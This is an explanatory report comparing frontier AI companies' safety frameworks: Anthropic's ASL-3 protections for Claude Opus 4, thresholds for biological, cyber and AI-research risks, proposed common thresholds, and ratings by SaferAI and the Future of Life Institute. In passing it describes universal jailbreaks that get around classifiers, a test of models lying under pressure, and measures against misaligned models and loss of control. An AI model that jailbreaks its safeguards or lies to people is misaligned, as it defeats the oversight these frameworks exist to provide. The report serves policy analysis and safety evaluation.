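Karnofsky wrote in September 2024 that even the best models probably lacked the tripwire capability. Eight months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a similar threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

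The threshold in question was the 2025 Report's example, Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons. Anthropic's system card, the testing report a company publishes with a new model, lists biological tests including virology tasks, questions about biological weapons, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and a trial with human participants.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes that trial in *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other companies it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

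The trial is closer to the ideal experiment than a set of questions is, but still far from it. Writing a plan does not require the manual skill that laboratory work does, and in a group of ten, one or two unusually able participants can shift the result.

Tests of Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's report that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". According to the same report, the model made critical errors that would have kept many people from succeeding, and it did about as well as its predecessor on some computational biology tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier model on some proxy tests for CBRN risk. Some of Anthropic's outside testers said the model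 performed in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested before.

Anthropic did not conclude from this that the model had crossed the threshold, but it switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections and kept testing.

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around all of a system's protections. Experts had told the company that making a biological weapon takes a long time and repeated help, so a method of getting many answers matters more than a single fact. Anthropic also began to pay outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, and they and other testers found a small number that might have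 worked. The company says it identified effective fixes.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls to protect model weights. One requires two people to authorise any access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights of a large model are a very big file, stealing them under this limit would take a long time, which gives the company more chance to notice. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers.

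Google's case illustrates the safety margin. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google reviewed the model because of "exceptional differences" from earlier ones, and found that it might have reached the alert threshold for the first critical level of CBRN help. An alert threshold is meant to be reached before the critical level, so the article overstates the finding when it concludes that the model could significantly aid people with few resources.

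Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5 system card as the third case. OpenAI requires safeguards at the "High" level, which is based on how much a model helps novices compared with 2021 tools. They say the three companies reported stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

### Why "could not rule out" was enough

Under Anthropic's policy, a model gets the stricter protections if it reaches a threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained this precaution in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

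This rule makes sense given what the tests can do. Once a model does well on the easy questions, the company loses its most easily gathered evidence that the model is safe, and evidence that it is dangerous takes much longer to gather. Anthropic found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. If companies waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards, they would release the models they were least sure about with the weakest protection. Adding unnecessary safeguards is also easier to correct than omitting necessary ones, because Anthropic can switch off classifiers it turns out not to need, but nobody can take back instructions that a terrorist has already received.

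*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines whether such tests measure the danger of amateurs developing biological weapons at all. If they measure it poorly, being unable to rule out a risk may be due more to the limits of the tests than to the model.

Karnofsky raises the related difficulty that a company can probably never completely rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, so one that took "rule out" literally would have to apply its strictest safeguards to every model. Anthropic avoids this by judging whether a model is "sufficiently far" below the threshold. Its conclusions varied. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model tested alongside Opus 4, did not come close to the threshold, and it ruled out the need for the still stricter ASL-4 protections for Opus 4 itself.

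Events at Anthropic also did not follow the simple order that an if-then commitment suggests. After releasing its previous model, which had shown some improvement on the biological tests, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory, and to start learning how to run them. When the unclear results for Opus 4 came in, the safeguards were nearly ready and needed only moderate extra computing power, so acting on a doubt was fairly easy. All three companies released their models, so none had to decide whether the same doubt would justify holding one back.

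## How do the frameworks differ?

Two companies' frameworks can cover the same subjects but contain very different commitments. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues compare the risks the twelve frameworks address, the levels into which each company sorts its models, and the safeguards for each level. They conclude that the frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

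### The twelve frameworks side by side

The table below summarizes their comparison and adds the strongest response each company promises. Where a company's text, as quoted by METR, is more detailed than the Report's summary, the table uses the company's text. "AI research" means AI that automates the development of AI.

| Company and version | Risks covered | How it grades a model | Strongest response |
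|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v2.2 (since replaced) | CBRN; AI research; cyber under assessment | AI Safety Levels (ASL) | Pause training, delete weights |
| OpenAI, Version 2 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | Halt development |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds | No release or further development while the risk is unacceptable |
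| Meta, 1.1 | Cyber; chemical and biological | Moderate, High, Critical | Stop development |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; autonomy | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Pause development and release |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyber; AI research | One critical threshold per risk | No release |
| G42 | Biological; cyber; perhaps autonomy and manipulation | Levels 1 to 4 | Pause work on capabilities |
| Magic | Cyber; AI research; self-replication; biological | Benchmark scores | Halt development |
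| Naver | Loss of control; misuse | Low risk, risk identified, high risk | No release |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Benchmark scores | No release outside set scores |
| Nvidia | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion; discrimination | Model risk scores 1 to 5 | Pause development "when necessary" |
| Cohere | Malicious use; harm in ordinary use | Likelihood and severity of harm, low to very high | Extra mitigations suited to the use |

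The companies' own frameworks add to or differ from the 2026 Report's summaries in a few places. According to the Report, Microsoft responds to High and Critical risks with further review and mitigations, but the company also promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. The Report describes xAI's thresholds as based on public benchmarks, but for biology and chemistry xAI uses an internal benchmark that it built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so outsiders cannot simply rerun the test. The Report also lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as a third risk for G42, but this risk is missing from the initial list of hazardous capabilities in G42's framework.

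Anthropic's row is out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' frameworks in July 2026 and treated OpenAI's Version 2 and Google DeepMind's Version 3.0 as current, but Anthropic had issued version 3.0 in February and version 3.2 by April. The other nine companies may also have revised their frameworks since December 2025.

In the rewrite that removed its pledge to pause development, Anthropic also dropped cyber operations, for which it had never settled on a threshold. It kept two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapon and an upper one for novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Version 3.2 no longer specifies in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed either threshold. Instead, a developer should make a compelling argument that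 the model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that the upper threshold, read literally, describes what many models can already do. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.7 had not passed the upper threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording.

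### Which risks count

Only Cohere and Nvidia include unlawful discrimination in their frameworks. This risk needs a different method from weapons or cyber attacks because discrimination happens in ordinary use, without an attacker, and builds up over many small decisions. A capability threshold is little help, since any model good enough to sort job applications can sort them unfairly. Cohere therefore assesses how likely and how severe a harm would be in the setting where a customer uses the model.

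Companies may also define the same risk differently. Meta's catastrophic cyber outcomes include widespread economic damage from AI that runs long confidence scams from start to finish. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled person using a model to discover valuable vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.

The companies' thresholds differ most for AI research. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic set its first threshold at a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's High level is a model that helps as much as giving each of its researchers a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Amazon's only threshold, which models could reach years after Anthropic's, is a model that replaces human researchers and fully automates the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models.

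### Where the threshold comes from

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their thresholds in words, as things a person could do with the model's help. These descriptions are closely tied to the harms the companies want to prevent, but someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" or "meaningfully" helping.

Magic and xAI prefer numerical thresholds. Magic's is 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A model that exceeds this score is capable enough that Magic must have proper tests for dangerous capabilities in place, though the score itself does not measure danger. Magic promises to halt further development until those tests are ready.

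xAI's numbers apply to what a model does, not what it could do. Its model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, xAI uses MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and the model must be dishonest less than half the time. Anyone can tell whether 49% is less than half. But a model that lied in 49% of these cases would pass, so a precise threshold can still be a lenient one.

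Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's High level for cyber attacks depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search. Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve, and Amazon doesn't say whether a rival's AI model counts as one of them. If it does, a model that only matches its competitors would count as giving no extra help, however dangerous they all are. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this problem, but the comparison becomes less realistic every year.

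### How often companies test, and how early they act

Naver aims to evaluate its systems for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It suggests using the amount of computing power as an indicator. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. A model that met neither threshold needed no further testing unless the officer in charge of the policy decided otherwise.

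OpenAI uses events to decide when to test. Its framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release, to internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to major changes such as publishing a model's weights. This approach works if the company notices the event. Testing on a fixed schedule also catches gradual improvements that nobody thought worth reporting, but it leads to some unnecessary tests.

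Bengio and colleagues also find that companies leave different margins between a test result and the threshold. Amazon applies its safeguards when evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied them unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. An unclear result would have led to stricter protections at Anthropic and, on a literal reading of Amazon's framework, to no change at Amazon.

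G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. This shortcut saves a smaller developer a lot of expensive testing, but any mistake in the original evaluation carries over.

### The strongest response

At the highest of Nvidia's five risk levels, the company must complete a detailed risk assessment and have an independent committee approve it. Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. It also refers to pausing development when necessary, but does not list a pause among its responses to any of the five levels. Amazon and Naver promise not to release a model whose risks they cannot control. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, G42 and Magic describe circumstances in which they would stop or pause development.

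Some of these promises are weaker than they appear. OpenAI says it will halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them in Version 2 of its framework, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Meta promises to protect the weights of a Critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

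Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable. A model that meets none of these conditions should presumably go no further, but Google DeepMind does not state outright that it will stop. In one example, it may consider security below the recommended level adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This condition would be easy to meet if the whole industry protected its weights badly.

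### One model under five frameworks

Suppose a model gives people with a basic scientific education meaningful help in making and releasing a known biological weapon. It cannot help anyone invent a new kind of weapon, and it cannot run a laboratory by itself. Under the framework versions in the 2026 Report, five companies would treat this model as follows.

| Company | Where the model falls | What the company must do |
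|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Secure the model during development; before release, add safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Anthropic | At the first CBRN threshold | Meet the ASL-3 standards for release and for security |
| Meta | Probably High, possibly Critical | If High, withhold the model and reduce the risk to moderate; if Critical and beyond mitigation, stop development |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Anything from documenting the mitigations to getting a committee's approval |
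| xAI | Depends on how often it answers | Keep answers below 1 in 20 restricted questions |

The example nearly meets OpenAI's definition of High. It falls short of Critical, which requires a highly dangerous new threat or a model that completes the whole engineering process without human help, so OpenAI could continue to develop this model. It is unclear how much protection would "sufficiently minimise" the risk. OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard case by case, and its leadership may accept whatever risk remains.

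Anthropic's threshold requires that the model "significantly" help someone both to create or obtain a weapon and to deploy it. A model that helped a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet this threshold less clearly. Anthropic would probably have responded to that doubt by applying stricter protections, as it did with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also gave more detail than OpenAI on how effective protections must be. Testers had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The security standard did not cover states that use novel methods of attack.

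Meta's framework classes a model as Critical if it would uniquely enable one of the company's threat scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Read literally, "uniquely" could exclude a model if a competitor's model already gave novices the same help. The scenarios also do not cover a novice with a high-impact weapon, because they pair people of low or moderate skill with medium-impact weapons and highly skilled groups with high-impact weapons.

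If Meta finds that a model enables a scenario, it would pause development and check whether an attacker would still face other barriers. If so, it would add a new scenario to its framework and assess the model again. This is reasonable because a successful simulated attack may leave out a step that is hard in reality, but it also lets Meta change the standard in the middle of a decision.

Nvidia's decisions are the hardest to predict. It bases a model's risk category on the model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, so the same knowledge of biology could score differently in a public chatbot and a specialised product. Level 3 requires documented mitigations with periodic review, and level 4 requires approval from a business unit's leader. None of the five levels automatically rules out release, although the committee at level 5 could presumably refuse it, and Nvidia could decide to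 pause development.

xAI's threshold measures how often a model answers restricted questions, not how much it is able to help. The same model would fail if it answered one restricted question in ten and pass if filters brought the rate down to one in thirty. This is partly reasonable, since a user gains nothing from knowledge that the model does not reveal, but a user can ask many times. If every question had a 5% chance of getting through, somebody who asked twenty would have about a 64% chance of at least one answer. The chance of getting a dangerous answer would be lower if the filters reliably stopped the most dangerous questions and let only milder ones through, but an average rate does not show whether they do. The threshold also does not protect against theft of the model's weights, which xAI separately promises to secure against motivated non-state attackers.

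### An attempt at common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues, including researchers from Brown University and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, try to replace such differences with a common minimum standard. Every company would have to act at or before a shared threshold, measured the same way, and could still set stricter thresholds of its own. The study compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

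For cyber attacks and biological weapons, the common unit is expected harm. For each type of attack, the researchers multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and add up the differences over all types of attack. They then multiply AI's share of the harm by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a company's servers, less for vetted users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

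Their calculation for cyber attacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's Senate Bill 53. Keeping the added cost below $1 billion would mean cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

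These figures show how the method works but are poor forecasts. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own estimates, and the figures leave out the help AI gives defenders. The California figure applies to a single incident, while the researchers' figure is a yearly total made up largely of small frauds. The researchers acknowledge all of this. Their firmest claim is that the damage from public access to such a model exceeds $1 billion for every estimate of total cybercrime in their range.

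The proposed floor is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on the dollar figures. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10 according to the later of two evaluations. Stronger safeguards would become mandatory once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The budget is fixed because models do better with more computing power, so a company could otherwise stay below the threshold by testing with little of it.

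To keep a single lucky run from deciding the result, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This does not work with the interval it uses (Clopper–Pearson), whose lower end is above zero after one success in any number of attempts. A single completed attack would therefore trigger the floor, and a model that gets more attempts is more likely to trigger it. This makes the proposal's requirement to fix the number of attempts in advance even more important.

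The two April models show how a missing threshold can matter. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack but triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, which no longer covered cyber operations. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but it had no published rule on when to do so, which left others without a standard for judging whether it should have.

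For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible floor. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of turning the agent into a usable weapon. The chance of doing both is 0.5%, and perfect advice on planning raises it only to 1%. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, but the harder stages involve materials, hands-on skill and delivery. There are also almost no real attacks from which to estimate the chances of success.

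The researchers can therefore only describe what a floor would look like. It might apply when AI doubles the estimated chance of a successful attack, as long as the improvement comes mainly from the practical stages. Anthropic's trials came close to a doubling overall, with scores 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance.

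Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe roughly the same lower threshold for biological weapons, but they have no shared test for whether a model has reached it.

For AI research, the proposed common threshold is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the existing trend for at least three months. The researchers chose the least strict of the three companies' thresholds because, they reasoned, all three have implicitly accepted it. They would measure progress by benchmark scores. Nobody could confirm the acceleration until it had lasted three months, and by then a company may have much more capable models than its safeguards were built for. OpenAI's Critical level also includes an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, which the common threshold leaves out.

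### Whether the variety is useful

The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report describes the variety as a sign of a young field. According to the update, this variety makes coordination and standardisation harder, but may also reveal over time which approaches are most effective.

Anterola and colleagues argue that coordination suffers when outsiders cannot compare thresholds, because a company can adopt a weaker one and still claim to meet similar commitments to its competitors, which puts pressure on them to match it. They quote Google DeepMind's statement that its approach effectively reduces risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

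Variety among the frameworks may not show what works. Frameworks mostly concern rare catastrophes, and if none happens, the strictest and laxest companies will have the same record. The twelve companies also differ in their models, their customers and how closely they follow their own rules, so a good result would be hard to attribute to the text of a framework. An attacker whom one company turns away can try another, which hides the benefit of the first company's safeguards.

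When companies adopt different rules, it can become clear sooner which ones people are able to apply. Anthropic found within months that its new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons were hard to interpret. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview showed the difference between having a cyber threshold and not having one. Both lessons came without a disaster, but they depended on companies publishing their rules and enough of their test results.

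*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published in the month of the Seoul deadline, summarises the thinking of companies, governments and researchers on how to write an effective framework. It divides a framework into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance, and identifies emerging practices in each. The twelve companies' December 2025 texts suggest that companies can agree on these headings more easily than on the level of danger at which they must act.

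A common minimum standard for how early companies must act would preserve most of the benefits of having different frameworks, because companies could still try different tests and safeguards. Such a standard is already feasible for cyber attacks, since a shared test exists and models have begun to complete it. For biological weapons, companies would first have to agree on how to measure the practical stages of an attack.

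## How do the frameworks compare with established risk management?

Aviation and nuclear regulators decide how much risk they will accept before they ask whether a particular aircraft or reactor is safe enough. The International AI Safety Report finds that AI companies' frameworks rarely state how much risk is acceptable and typically lack the quantitative risk thresholds used in those industries. The frameworks also seldom connect a model's capability to the amount of harm it would lead to, and they do not fully align with international standards for risk management.

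*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. A common rule requires operators to reduce risks between two such limits as far as reasonably practicable.

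In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the safety limit for aircraft, so manufacturers cannot choose a looser one. AI companies set their own thresholds, most of which are based on model capabilities.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, depends on the likelihood and severity of a harm. The following example uses invented figures to show the difference.

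Suppose a company sets its capability threshold at the point where a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, and its risk threshold at one additional expected death per year. Additional expected deaths are the added yearly probability of an attack multiplied by the number of people the attack would kill, assumed here to be 10,000.

| Invented case | Above the capability threshold? | Added chance of an attack per year | Added expected deaths per year | Above the risk threshold? |
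|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, open to the public | Yes | 50 in 100,000 | 5 | Yes |
| Same model, vetted users only | Yes | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2 | No |
| Weaker model, weights published | No | 20 in 100,000 | 2 | Yes |

The first two cases look the same under the capability threshold, although vetting the users makes the risk 25 times smaller. A sensible company would notice this when choosing its safeguards. The third case is more worrying, because a model below the capability threshold might get no extra safeguards even though it exceeds the risk threshold.

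According to Ziosi and colleagues, capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible. They often leave out circumstances outside the model, such as who wants to carry out an attack. This makes it harder to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be.

But a real company would not know the probabilities in the table. If the chance in the second case were ten times higher, the expected deaths would rise to 2 and the model would exceed the limit. A company can at least test what its model can do.

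### What international standards ask for

International standards are documents that experts draw up by consensus and update every few years. The Oxford-led study *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with several of these standards, including ISO 31000, on risk management in general, and ISO 14971, on medical devices.

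Under established risk management standards, an organisation first sets criteria for judging risks. It then looks for risks, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and compares the estimates with its criteria. If a risk is too high, the organisation reduces it and assesses what remains.

AI companies' frameworks resemble established risk management, but Ziosi and colleagues find that they omit some steps or cover them only briefly. Companies usually start from a fixed list of risks, such as CBRN weapons and cyber attacks, whereas risk management standards describe a procedure for finding risks. The companies rely heavily on model evaluations and seldom explain how a test result translates into a likelihood or severity of harm. It is also unclear whether the levels in a framework are comparable across risks, so a "High" rating for cyber attacks may represent a different amount of risk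 than a "High" rating for biological weapons.

Companies rarely explain why they chose a particular threshold. Anthropic explained more than most, writing that it loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. This comparison explains why the framework has levels, but it gives little basis for deciding where one should end and the next begin.

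The medical device standard also allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically checking how the differences between the devices could affect the hazards. Some AI companies take a similar shortcut. Meta, for example, uses comparable models to decide which evaluations to run, but it is unclear whether it makes such a check.

The frameworks have some advantages over established standards. The standards are often abstract, and most of those for AI predate general-purpose models. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while companies revise their frameworks within months. The frameworks also contain useful practices that Ziosi and colleagues rarely find in general standards, such as early signs that trigger deeper testing, stress tests by outsiders and staged release. The researchers recommend combining the frameworks with the standards.

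The standards also allow an organisation to express risk in words, on a rough scale or as a number, depending on the purpose. A framework without a numerical threshold can therefore still meet a standard, provided the company defines its criteria, justifies them and applies them consistently.

### SaferAI's scores

Part of the International AI Safety Report's criticism draws on work by SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal to adapt risk management from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries to AI.

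The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework received 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

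Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
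| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on open-ended red teaming, and the other three scored at most 10%. In this kind of red teaming, testers explore a model without a list of known dangers, looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% on a separate criterion about spotting new risks after release. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first framework provided for a team to identify new categories of risk, so a company can commit to such work.

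Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, in terms that outsiders could verify. Stelling and colleagues give the example of less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. Some companies specify the harm but not the probability they would accept. For example, xAI's threshold for misuse refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Without a stated probability, a company could regard almost any decision as consistent with its aim of preventing a catastrophe.

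The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. OpenAI lists properties that would make a misaligned model acceptable, such as being unable to carry out dangerous tasks on its own, but does not explain how it would establish them to a measurable standard. Anthropic intended to develop an affirmative case that such a model was safe, but had no plan for doing so. The scores are low partly because nobody yet knows which measures would work.

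### Adopting one another's best practices

A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that much of the gap may come from companies' choices, because each of these practices already appears in at least one company's written framework.

The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer plenty of examples to follow. G42 was the only company with a dedicated management committee for risk, and scored 90% for it. Anthropic was the only one with a clearly defined executive risk officer, while eight companies scored zero on that criterion. Companies could appoint such an officer or set up an internal audit team without a scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis, by contrast, even a framework combining the companies' best practices would score only 39%, and nobody has developed a method of measuring AI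 risk for companies to copy.

Companies outside the five that the researchers count as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leading companies may therefore have something to learn from smaller ones. Stelling and colleagues also consider another explanation, that a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot because it may never have to act on the promise.

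The combined score of 54% is probably a little too high, because taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion tends to pick out those where the researchers were too generous. Practices from twelve very different companies also might not work together in a single company. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so some of the practices it now presents as examples may have been its own suggestions.

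### What a score can show

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only documents, so a company with careful internal procedures and a short framework would score lower than it deserves, and one that makes detailed promises and ignores them would score higher. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

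The assessments also measured whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for a capability threshold that is much too high to catch a dangerous model. Showing which company manages risk best would also require evidence from inside the companies.

Some of the scoring is debatable. According to the study, no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. But xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions looks like one, though the researchers may have counted it under another criterion. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with their judgements, and they published their reasons for each one so others can check them.

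The percentages depend on weights the researchers chose and a benchmark they call aspirational, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. The scores are more useful for finding specific omissions. For example, a reader can confirm, without agreeing with SaferAI's weights, that a company does not state what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

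### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its aims affect what it measures. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assigned the grades.

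The index covers nine companies and much more than their frameworks, including safety incidents, whistleblowing and military work. No company received an overall grade above C+, which was also the highest in the winter 2025 edition. The grades for safety frameworks alone were:

| Company | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
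| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

The last four companies have no published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing general safety commitments. Their grades are only one step below xAI's, even though xAI has a framework, so this part of the index also measures more than the quality of a document.

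The reviewers found that companies still rarely use quantitative thresholds, which leaves the public unsure what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. Several companies had revised their frameworks since SaferAI scored them, evidently without fixing this. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and makes similar recommendations to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

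Agreement among these assessments is weaker confirmation than it appears. The institute assessed frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades. SaferAI staff helped write the Oxford-led comparison, and Malcolm Murray, one of the SaferAI study's lead researchers, is also an author of the 2026 Report. Much of the criticism therefore comes from a small group of people who share a view of good risk management.

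### Risk management without failure statistics

The main objection to that idea is that AI companies lack the information older industries have. An aircraft engineer can estimate the chance of a rare crash from the known failure rates of parts. AI companies have almost no real biological attacks to learn from, and little historical data on loss of control. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues warned that numbers can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A company could also use an invented probability to make a risky release look scientific.

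The aviation limit is also an imperfect model for misuse because it covers failures of the aircraft, whereas a terrorist looks for ways around the safety system. The chance of an attack can change quickly when someone publishes a new jailbreak, so an estimate made before release may soon be out of date.

Safety cases, another borrowed method, were developed for mature technical systems, and Ziosi and colleagues note that they become less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has identified. The companies' near-zero scores on searching for unknown risks are therefore more serious, because a convincing argument about the known risks could give false reassurance about the rest.

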